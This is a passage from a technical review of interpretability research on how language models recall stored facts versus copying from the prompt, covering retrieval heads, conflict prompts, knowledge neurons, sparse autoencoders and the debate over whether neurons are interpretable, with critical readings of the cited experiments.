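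Some copying doesn't depend on a repeated phrase. Oskin identified 16 heads, mostly in layers 15 to 22, that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token and are especially useful for predicting what the model will write next. He compared them with a simple rule that selects the earlier occurrence with the longest matching phrase before it. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads gave a prediction, they were right and the rule was wrong. In roughly 80% of those cases, the words before the current token had nothing in common with the words before the earlier occurrence. For example, the heads completed "said the" with "sergeant" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier.

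The heads seem to use the passage's topic, which the model can represent only with the help of associations in its weights. Stored knowledge may therefore help determine which part of the prompt the model copies.

The measurements also complicate experiments that disable heads. Only one of the 1,024 heads devoted nearly all its attention to a single kind of target. The median head devoted 23% of its attention to its most common kind of target. A head that scores highly on random tokens probably has several other functions on prose, and disabling the head removes those too.

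### Prompts that contradict a stored fact

In a conflict prompt, a false statement sets the model's stored answer against one it could copy. The false-capital experiment by Yu and colleagues is of this kind. To find the heads that favour each answer, they calculated

preference of a head = (vector the head adds) · (vocabulary vector of "Warsaw" − vocabulary vector of "London")

for prompts that give London as the capital of Poland. A positive number favours the stored answer. They used 100 prompts on which the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia gave the stored city and 100 on which it gave the city in the prompt. Of its 384 heads, they chose one in layer 15 as the "memory head" and one in layer 19 as the "in-context head".

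Multiplying the memory head's value vector by −0.7 produced the large shift towards the city in the prompt, while scaling the in-context head had a weaker effect. The negative factor reverses the memory head's contribution, so a head that used to raise the score of "Warsaw" now lowers it. This is a good way to control the outcome, but it doesn't show that the model needs the head to recall capitals. Testing that would require setting the factor to zero and leaving out the false statement.

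Despite its general name, the memory head also seems specialised. Yu and colleagues examined its weights and found that it promotes geographic information, and they report that the mechanism doesn't necessarily generalise to other tasks.

They also found that copying depends on training, so the mechanism doesn't copy every token equally well. The more common the false city was in the training text, the less often the models copied it. For example, the models were more likely to copy Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, than Beijing.

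*Competition of Mechanisms* used a wider range of facts, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The 10,000 test prompts included only facts that GPT-2 small completes correctly without the false statement. The model still gave the false answer a higher score than the true one in 96% of cases. This figure is an imperfect measure of how strongly copying beats recall, because "Redefine" implies that the false statement should be treated as true.

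The researchers compared the residual stream with the vocabulary vectors at each position and layer. In early layers, the true answer scored highest at the subject ("iPhone"), and the false answer scored highest where it appears in the prompt. At the last position, the false answer pulled ahead after the fifth layer, and attention contributed more to its lead than the MLP layers did. The heads that favoured the true answer attended to the false answer and worked mainly by lowering its score.

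A conflict prompt only reveals which answer wins, so a change in the winner doesn't show whether recall became stronger or copying weaker. In an invented example, "Apple" scores 12 and "Google" scores 14, so the model answers "Google". If a head subtracts 3 from "Google", the model answers "Apple", although the score for "Apple", the stored fact, hasn't changed. The researchers could also favour the true answer by multiplying a few attention weights from the last position to the false answer in particular heads, which strengthens the suppression of copying.

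Some heads may serve both recall and copying. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two heads that carry a country's name to the last position. One of them also turns the country into its capital. The other can't do this and is active even in tasks that rely only on the prompt, where it seems to amplify whatever answer is already strong.

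It is also unclear how far the division between heads extends to newer models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found that the heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised.

### Contextual entrainment

A false statement might also influence the model simply because it contains the false answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models give a higher score to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, which they call contextual entrainment. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. Such words normally have a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and an earlier appearance can raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. The effect appeared in GPT-2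 XL and four Llama models.

Unlike induction, entrainment doesn't need a repeated token as a trigger, but the meaning of the context still affects it. In a question about Greece, a false statement such as "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" more than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia".

To find the heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B, Niu and colleagues trained a mask that switches heads off. They rewarded it for widening the gap between the right answer and the distracting word, and for switching off few heads. For questions about capitals, it selected 36 of the 1,024 heads. These are the average results on test questions preceded by a distracting statement about another country:

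| | All heads on | 36 heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the right capital | 20.68 | 21.21 |
| Score of the distracting word | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Rank of the distracting word | 37.5 | 1,289.6 |

The word's average rank in the unmodified model was 1,756.7 without any distracting statement, so switching off the heads removed most of the effect. Almost all of the change comes from the distracting word's lower score. The modified model still recalled capitals and most other facts about as well as before, and its accuracy on tasks it had to learn from examples in the prompt fell by only 0.2% to 3%.

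Part of the false answer's advantage in conflict prompts may therefore come from entrainment. "The capital of Poland is London" would raise the score of "London" even if the model ignored the claim about Poland. A control prompt that mentions London in an unrelated sentence would show how large this effect is.

The mask selected different heads for each kind of fact, from 30 heads for a country's language to 110 for the company that makes a product. Niu and colleagues argue that this is evidence against sorting a model's heads into fixed memory and context groups.

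### Retrieval heads and a single dissociation

Copying is most useful in long documents, where the answer may be thousands of tokens back. In the standard test, researchers hide a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and ask the model about it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* to find the attention heads that do the copying. They counted a head as copying a token when the token it attended to most was in the needle and matched the token the model was generating.

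retrieval score of a head = number of needle tokens the head copies / number of tokens in the needle

Each head's score is an average over about 600 tests per model. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Masking the top 50 heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads lowered it far less.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model without its retrieval heads could still use stored knowledge. When Mistral-7B-Instruct had to answer benchmark questions without writing out its reasoning, masking the heads made little difference. The researchers presume that these answers come from knowledge stored mainly in the MLP layers. But the benchmarks included mathematics problems and multi-step questions, and the test didn't establish that the answers were stored facts.

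The retrieval score also misses heads that don't copy literally. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) studies questions whose answer shares no words with the part of the needle that identifies it. If the text connects Yuki with the Eiffel Tower and the question asks who has been to Paris, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and add the direction for "Yuki". The attended token and the generated token differ, so this doesn't count toward the head's retrieval score.

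Their method, LOCOS, scores each head by what it adds to the residual stream:

contribution of position j = attention to j × (vocabulary vector of the answer · vector the head computes from j)

score = contributions from the needle − contributions from an equally long stretch of other text

In an illustrative example from the paper, a needle of 12 tokens contributes 4.7 to the score of "Yuki". The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens. Subtracting 0.23 from 4.7 gives the head a score of 4.47 at that step. Without the subtraction, a head that raises the score of "Yuki" regardless of what it attends to would look like a retrieval head.

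Gema and colleagues disabled the top heads by replacing each head's query with an average one, so its attention no longer depended on the current text. They tested six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families on NoLiMa, a benchmark of such non-literal questions, and measured how closely the output matched the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3:

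| Heads disabled | NoLiMa score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Random heads, up to 50 | 0.358 to 0.402 |
| 50 heads with the highest copying score | 0.292 |
| 50 heads chosen by attention to the needle | 0.148 |
| 50 heads chosen by LOCOS | 0.000 |

The method selects heads that raise the answer's score, so disabling them might lower the score no matter which part of the text they draw on. To test this, the researchers also disabled the 50 heads at the bottom of the ranking, which contribute strongly to the answer but from text outside the needle. This had almost no effect, so it matters where in the text the contribution comes from.

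They then tested the damaged models on popular general-knowledge questions, on the countries of well-known cities, and on additions and subtractions such as 47 + 23. Accuracy stayed near its original level. They also calculated a dissociation score, the relative drop in retrieval minus the relative drop in average accuracy on these three tests. A score of 1 means that retrieval is gone and average accuracy on the three tests is unchanged. In all six models, LOCOS reached a higher maximum score than the other methods.

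This is a single dissociation because the study doesn't identify components whose removal harms recall and spares retrieval. Disabling the entrainment heads similarly reduced the prompt's influence and largely spared stored facts, so the two studies together don't make a double dissociation. Experiments that edit a model's weights and then compare closed-book with open-book questions can test whether recall can be harmed while retrieval is spared.

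This single dissociation is informative because earlier experiments suggested that recall is more fragile than retrieval. If so, crude damage should impair recall first, but disabling these 50 heads destroyed retrieval and spared recall. Disabling random heads did little harm to retrieval, so the result isn't simply due to the number of heads disabled.

The tests also differ in prompt length. The retrieval prompts were 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, while the recall and arithmetic examples in the paper are single short questions. A head given an average query spreads its attention roughly evenly over the prompt, so each token would receive about 10% of the attention in a ten-token question but about 0.03% in a 3,000-token text. The damage may therefore be far milder in short prompts, whatever the task. Asking the recall questions after several thousand tokens of irrelevant text would show whether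 the task or the prompt length explains the difference in results.

The arithmetic results also show that the damaged model can still use its prompt to some extent, because adding 47 and 23 requires bringing both numbers from the prompt to the last position. But the model has lost the ability to find something in a long text. Literal copying also declined in five of the six models, though less than non-literal retrieval. Disabling the 50 heads lowered scores on other long-text benchmarks too. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, for example, dropped from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs.

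Non-literal retrieval may work only over short distances. Oskin found that models could find a passage from a description about 95% of the time when it was close to the question, but 0% to 16% of the time when it was 32,000 or 128,000 tokens away. When the question repeated a key word from the passage, they still succeeded about 90% of the time.

### Heads that change from token to token

Studies that disable a fixed list of heads assume that the same heads do the copying throughout an answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the literal copying criterion to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at any one step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once.

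The paper compares the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 best on average. It divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either, and this ratio averages 0.35. The paper presents this as low overlap, but with 13 active heads and 20 on the list, the ratio cannot exceed 0.65. A ratio of 0.35 corresponds to between eight and nine shared heads, so by this rough calculation about two thirds of the active heads are on the fixed list at a typical step. The active heads differ more between consecutive tokens, where the ratio of 0.28 corresponds to five or six shared heads out of 13.

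Lin and colleagues also ran the model once to find the heads that were copying at each step, masked those heads, and generated the token again. Accuracy on the needle test fell from 1.0 to 0 when they masked 20 heads, although other heads, many of them on the fixed list, started to copy in their place. Masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list did less damage. The comparison favours the changing set, because the researchers selected it by checking which heads were attending to the right token at that moment. Still, it shows that a fixed list misses some heads that can copy, so a model that still retrieves after researchers disable the list may be using other heads. The same could be true of recall.

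### Recall and reasoning

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* reports the double dissociation that the retrieval studies lack, but between recall and multi-step reasoning. The researchers recorded which layers, heads and neurons responded differently to the two kinds of prompt and then disabled the ones that favoured each kind:

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
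|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

By the measure from the invented example about capitals, selectivity is 0.88 (15/17) for recall and 0.82 (14/17) for reasoning. But both effects are small, so most of each ability remains without the components that supposedly support it.

The test set had 60 prompts, 30 of each kind. If the percentages refer to accuracy on these prompts, the two main effects amount to four or five prompts each, and a 2% effect amounts to less than one. According to the abstract, the pattern is consistent across Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral models, but the methods section describes only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work.

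The evidence on layers also doesn't fit the paper's main claim, that early and middle layers support recall and deeper layers support reasoning. In the paper's cross-validation of a 28-layer model, the layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, and the 15 that favoured recall ranged from 3 to 25.

About 74% of the heads (583) showed a consistent preference, and roughly a third of the neurons passed a strict test for specialisation. Such widespread differences could easily come from the prompts themselves. An example of a recall prompt is "What is the capital of France?" The matching reasoning prompt states that Paris is the French capital and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. This prompt is much longer and contains the answer. A model could simply copy "Europe", so the apparent division between recall and reasoning may partly be one between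 recall and copying. The set also includes language puzzles that do require the model to infer rules, but their rules and vocabulary come from the prompt too. The result is weak evidence for separate circuits, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with more prompts and models.

### Correct answers without recall

All of these tests need prompts on which the model recalls a fact, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee that it did. A model asked for the native language of someone with an Italian name may answer "Italian" because of the name, without having stored anything about the person. It may also give the most common answer to that type of question and happen to be right. The small models trained on invented biographies did something similar early in training, when they had learned how common each birthplace was but nothing about individuals.

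*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) presents PRISM, a method for building test sets that distinguish between exact recall of a fact, recall based on heuristics such as surface cues, guesswork, and generic language modelling, where the model continues a text that doesn't ask for a fact. Each model needs its own test sets, since one model may have stored a fact that another can only guess.

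They then applied causal tracing and information flow analysis to each set. They confirmed that MLP layers in the middle of the model are important for exact recall, but found that late MLP layers at the last position were critical for guesswork and heuristics.

Most studies of recall select their prompts by whether the model gives the right answer. Meng and colleagues did this for their 1,000 tracing prompts, and *Competition of Mechanisms* for its 10,000 conflict prompts. This removes wrong guesses but keeps lucky ones and answers based on surface cues. Suppose restoring the middle MLP layers recovers 10 percentage points on prompts with exact recall and 1 point on the others. If the others make up 40% of the prompts, the average is 6.4 points, which describes neither group. A late effect that comes only from the guesses would also appear in the average, and researchers might mistake it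 for a second stage of recall.

Guesses can also distort tests that use conflict prompts. A false statement in the prompt probably overrides a guess based on a name or on frequency more easily than it overrides a well-learned fact. A test set with many guesses would then make copying look stronger against real recall than it is, and a head that seems to promote stored facts might only be promoting common answers.

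Saynova and colleagues also found that the middle MLP layers matter for both exact recall and generic language modelling. A strong effect in those layers therefore isn't enough to show that the model retrieved a stored fact to make a prediction.

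## Reading neurons and learned features

Researchers can also look for stored facts in the MLP layers by examining what each neuron responds to and what it adds to the residual stream. That would be enough if every fact had its own neuron. But each fact may be spread over many neurons, in which case researchers may first need a better unit of analysis than the neuron. They have spent much of the time since 2023 looking for one.

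### What neurons respond to

Mor Geva and colleagues tested their lookup proposal in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). They picked ten neurons at random from each layer of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 training texts that activated it most and asked human annotators what the texts had in common. The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned wording, such as texts ending in "substitutes", while many in the upper layers were topics, such as television shows.

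To study the values, the researchers compared each neuron's value vector with the vocabulary vectors. They checked whether the highest-scoring token was the one that followed the text that activated the neuron most. In the lower layers this almost never happened. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, far above chance but still low. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's highest-scoring token was not the highest-scoring token of any of its neurons.

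This study found that neurons respond to recognisable patterns (words and topics) and that a layer's prediction usually comes from many neurons together. Later papers often cite it for the claim that MLP layers store facts, but it didn't test whether any neuron was needed for a particular fact.

### Knowledge neurons

Damai Dai and colleagues did test this, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022). They worked with BERT, an older transformer that fills in a missing word anywhere in a sentence. For a neuron with activation a on some prompt, they calculated

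attribution = a × (average slope of the right answer's probability as the activation rises from 0 to a)

They did this for several wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons with high attributions on most of them, which should remove neurons that respond to one particular phrasing. About four neurons per fact remained. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by about 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31%. Facts with different relations shared almost none of these neurons.

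These results show that a few neurons influence the expression of a fact, but the fact usually survives their removal. An answer with a probability of 0.60 would still have about 0.43 afterward. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", which introduced ROME, also found that changing knowledge neurons was a poor way to insert new facts into GPT-2 XL.

Jingcheng Niu and colleagues challenged the thesis in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024) by applying the same method to grammar, such as whether a singular or plural noun should follow "this". The method found neurons for grammar too, and editing them changed the model's grammatical preferences, so the method can't by itself identify stored facts. The edits also shifted probabilities more readily than they changed the model's top answer. Niu and colleagues concluded that the thesis is at best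 an oversimplification and that the patterns in MLP weights don't amount to knowledge.

That last step depends on the definition of knowledge. A link between "France" and "Paris" in the weights is still a stored fact, even if the same layer stores rules of grammatical agreement in the same way. The objection is a stronger argument against the method than against the claim that MLP layers store facts.

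In *Darkness Visible*, Peter Balogh (2026) applied the attribution method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons. He took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons appeared on 16 to 19 of the 20 lists. If these neurons stored the facts, the lists for Paris, Jupiter and the chemical symbol for gold should have differed. Setting a prompt's 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average.

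Balogh concludes that the neurons route information rather than store it. He describes recognisable roles for 27 of the layer's neurons. Five fire almost in unison and push the prediction towards words like "the" and "and". Ten mostly lower the scores of wrong candidates. Seven others fire together when the next word is easy to predict. On average, the layer raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 when none of these seven is active, and lowers it by 0.020 when all seven are.

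He also looked for facts in the roughly 3,040 remaining neurons. For each of 160 factual prompts, he added up the neurons' outputs, starting with the strongest, and checked where the right answer ranked. The right answer reached the top ten in only 18 cases. These were mostly phrases that allow few continuations, such as "300,000 km per", where the top-ranked word was "second". In the prompt about France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

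This is good evidence that the last layer of GPT-2 small doesn't look up capitals. It is much weaker evidence for the general thesis, because causal tracing and the enrichment experiments place the lookup in earlier layers, at the position of the subject. Balogh suggests that his result changes the interpretation of ROME, but ROME edits a middle layer, and he accepts that middle layers can promote the right answer. The word "routing" is also too strong for some of the 27 neurons. Removing the neuron that signals which path is active has almost no effect, so that neuron doesn't control the path.

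The increase of 8.0 points is also odd. By Dai's formula, a neuron's attribution equals the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero, so removing neurons with positive attributions should lower the probability. Either the ranking included neurons with negative attributions or the neurons interact strongly. In both cases, a high rank is poor evidence that a neuron stores a fact.

### Athletes and their sports

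In 2023, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team tried to trace how a model looks up a fact, instead of searching for single neurons. They gave Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The task suits this purpose because many people are called Michael and many are called Jordan, so the model has to combine the two names before it can look up the sport.

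The team found that early attention layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combination into a vector that contains information about the person. A simple linear projection can recover the sport from that vector, and later layers only have to extract it and carry it to the end of the prompt. The team compares the MLP layers' output to the starting vector "Michael Jordan" would have if it were a single token in the model's vocabulary.

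The next question was how the five layers produce this vector. One possibility was a single-step lookup, in which neurons detect a combination such as "Michael" with "Jordan" and add that person's attributes. Another was "hash and lookup", in which the first layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code that serves only to distinguish it from other names, and the later layers map each code to a sport. Researchers would find meaningful neurons or directions if the first were true, but in the extreme form of the second, nothing between the name and the sport would be meaningful.

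The team found no readable account of how the model looked up the sport. No single layer performed the lookup, and the sport became gradually easier to read over several layers. Cutting the connections between these layers broke the lookup, so they weren't just repeating the same work in parallel. The researchers found no small set of neurons responsible, and no intermediate stage with a meaning they could name. The small models they trained to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels were no easier to interpret, even though they knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked.

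The failure in the small models can't be blamed on messy natural text. The obstacle is probably the kind of task. Adding numbers involves intermediate results, such as a carried digit, that are useful for many inputs, but looking up athletes' sports doesn't, because one Michael's sport can't be inferred from another's. Training therefore doesn't favor meaningful intermediate steps, and any weights that distinguish the names will work.

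The team recommended treating the early layers as a lookup table without readable structure and studying what later layers do with the output. That advice assumes that models look up other facts the way they look up athletes' sports, which the team had not tested. But it fits the theory of linear memories, where the stored pairs are easy to use even though no individual weight belongs to any of them. The experiment located the lookup and showed when the result becomes readable, but how the weights store individual facts remained unknown.

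### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A lookup that can't be read from individual neurons might be readable from other directions. Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models represent features as overlapping directions. If the hypothesis is right, researchers can try to recover those directions by training a second network.

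A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In its standard form, it computes

f = ReLU(Ex + c)

x̂ = Df + b

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of D, which usually has a fixed length of one, is that feature's direction. The dictionary typically contains many times more features than x has numbers. Training minimises

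loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all feature strengths)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the network for using many features. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

The second term also affects which features the network finds. Suppose a vector contains "in France" with strength 3 and "in Europe" with strength 1, at right angles to each other. Two separate features reproduce the vector exactly with a penalty of 4λ, but a single feature in the combined direction does the same with a penalty of about 3.16λ. If the two concepts always appear in this proportion, the autoencoder lowers its loss by merging them, even if the model later uses them separately. This is a particular problem for facts, because attributes of the same entity tend to occur together.

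An autoencoder trained on an MLP layer's output might show that the layer has added "basketball", but it doesn't show what in the input caused this. A transcoder, which is a sparse substitute for the layer, addresses the problem by predicting the layer's output from its input:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all feature strengths)

Here x is the input to the MLP layer and x̂ is the transcoder's approximation of the layer's output. Each feature has a row of E, the key, which determines the inputs it responds to, and a column of D, the value, which determines what it adds to the output. A feature that responds to "Michael Jordan" and adds "basketball" would be one human-readable entry in the lookup.

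Transcoders also make it easier to connect one lookup to the next. If an earlier feature adds direction d and a later feature has key e, the earlier feature's direct effect on the later one's input is the earlier feature's strength times d · e. This dot product is the same for every prompt. With ordinary MLP layers in between, the effect also depends on which neurons are active.

However, a transcoder can make a layer look more like a table than it is. The distributed memories from the theory store far more facts than they have neurons. A transcoder with one feature per fact could reproduce such a layer's output perfectly, even though no part of the layer corresponds to any one feature. A "Michael Jordan, basketball" feature therefore describes what the layer does with that input, but not how the weights store the fact. Rare facts may not get a feature at all, since a fact that appears once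 in many millions of tokens contributes almost nothing to the transcoder's training loss.

Barez and colleagues discuss further problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a "capital city" feature might not activate on Paris because the "Paris" feature already includes that information. Anyone who looked only at the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent Paris as a capital.

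Sparse autoencoders have also produced interpretable features from transformers with random weights, which can't have stored any facts, so a feature that looks meaningful may not be a product of learning. This is possibly because text is itself a mixture of many items, each rare, and a random network largely preserves this structure. Average interpretability scores often can't show whether an autoencoder has found anything more complex, so testing for stored facts requires intervening on the features.

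### Changing the country but not the continent

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed such a test in *RAVEL*. It contains entities of several kinds, such as cities, each with several attributes, such as country, continent and language. A method has to find the part of a vector that represents one attribute. For example, the researchers run the model on Paris and on Tokyo and copy the supposed country part from the Tokyo run into the Paris run. They then ask the model about Paris and record two scores:

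cause = share of cases in which the country changes to Japan

isolate = share of cases in which the other attributes stay as they were

The overall score is the average of the cause and isolate scores. Copying the complete vector for Tokyo would ideally give a cause score of 100% and an isolate score of 0%, and copying nothing would give the reverse. Both of these useless methods average 50%, so an overall score has to be well above 50% to be good evidence that a method works.

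In these tests, a supervised method did best. It searches for directions by training directly on the task, using the requirements for several attributes at once. Sparse autoencoders, which learn their features without information about the attributes, did worse.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) looked at this gap more closely in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They tested four public autoencoders on facts about which country and continent cities are in. For each autoencoder, they trained a mask that selected which features to copy from one city to another. As a lower baseline, they applied the same kind of mask to the raw numbers in the model's vector. As an upper baseline, they used distributed alignment search, a supervised method that can choose any directions. The autoencoders struggled to match the raw numbers, and none came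 close to the supervised method.

The supervised method's success shows that the vectors do contain directions a researcher can use to change the country while leaving the continent largely unchanged. The autoencoders had failed to provide those directions as features or small groups of features, as one would expect if autoencoders merge attributes that occur together. But because a supervised search optimises for the desired effect, it might find a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

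Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found similar results with *MIB*, a larger benchmark of interpretability methods that includes RAVEL. In its tests of how well methods find particular variables in a model, supervised alignment search again did best, and autoencoder features did no better than the standard dimensions of hidden vectors. These papers call those dimensions "neurons", but each is one of the numbers in a hidden vector, whereas an MLP neuron sits between an MLP layer's two matrices. The comparison therefore doesn't show that MLP neurons are better units than learned features.

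It is also hard to judge whether a method has isolated country from continent. If a model derives the continent from the country, changing Paris's country to Japan should change its continent to Asia. RAVEL counts this as a failure to isolate the country, although the method may have found the right direction. A geometric memory would create the same difficulty, since moving one city changes its relation to many others.

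### A lookup inside a longer computation

In a multi-step question, researchers can check whether the model uses the result of one lookup in the next. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". The prompt names neither Texas nor Austin, so the model can't copy the answer.

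They replaced the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to all the later ones. They then used it to build an attribution graph for the prompt, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each one directly affected the others and the output. In simplified form, the graph has two branches. "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Both branches lead to features that promote "Austin".

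The researchers then tested the graph by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features taken from a similar prompt, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Features for other places worked too, and those for the Byzantine Empire changed the answer to "Constantinople". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step, because a single stored association between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce that answer.

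The graph also contains a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. The model evidently combines two lookups with this shortcut, which might only be an association between two cities that often appear together in text. Evaluating only the answer would not reveal that the model uses both.

The graph leaves much of the computation unexplained. Its error nodes hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and it takes the attention patterns from the original run as given. It can therefore show that information about Dallas reached the last position, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". The researchers also grouped related features by hand and removed those with little influence. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanism.

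The Dallas graph also does little to help find the weights that hold the fact. A cross-layer feature can write to many layers, so a single "Texas" feature may represent a lookup that the model spreads over several MLP layers, as Pythia did with athletes. The graph shows retrieval in a form that people can follow, but it doesn't show where in the original model the retrieval happens.

### The dispute over clean neurons

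The effort to replace neurons rests on the belief that they are too mixed to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was mostly mistaken. He had helped establish that belief by coauthoring the 2020 article that introduced one of its best-known examples, a neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

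He now thinks this neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

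The superposition account is that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated things because they rarely occur together. Cammarata proposes an alternative called recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and gradually extends to neighbouring ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. The grouping carries almost no information under superposition, but under recursive generalization each step has a reason, and researchers can observe the steps by following the neuron through training.

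Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in a gated MLP can have a positive or negative activation, so it can add or subtract its value vector. Each of these two directions is called a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood.

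He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many of the weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these are one thing or three is partly a matter of definition. In smaller samples limited to strong activations, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

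The 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but that figure was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that when he returned to the same model with modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Because the model hadn't changed, the whole difference comes from better tools and different criteria, but we can't tell from the two figures how much each contributed.

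The critics mostly question the criteria and how much follows from them. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, since its effect may depend on which other neurons fire at the same time.

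*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, adds two more doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who co-wrote RAVEL, considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict the 90%, because a short label for a neuron falls far short of explaining how the model uses it.

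In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) replaced some of the preliminary audits with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token. They traced which components drive a neuron and which ones use its output, then grouped these uses into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

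They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. From a description alone, another model could predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random texts. This comparison is fairly easy because a description such as "mentions Colorado" rules out most random text. In a harder test, which covered only strong activations, a model had to predict the activations token by token. The researchers removed the neuron and substituted the predicted activations, which repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired.

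It therefore matters how much the weak activations contribute, and Tigges and colleagues tested this by setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each step. The model's average loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the strong activations account for most of the model's performance on language in general. The result is weaker evidence about stored facts, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on a specific fact.

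A small rise in average loss is compatible with a large drop in factual recall. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For illustration, suppose the average loss is 2.0 and one token in 50 depends on a stored fact. A rise of 2.9% then adds 0.058 per token. If the whole increase came from the factual tokens, their loss would rise by 2.9 each, and the probability of an answer that was at 0.90 would fall to 0.05. Nothing suggests that the damage was this concentrated, but average loss can't rule it out. A more direct test would measure factual recall, especially for rare facts, with the weak activations removed.

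### One topic or one fact

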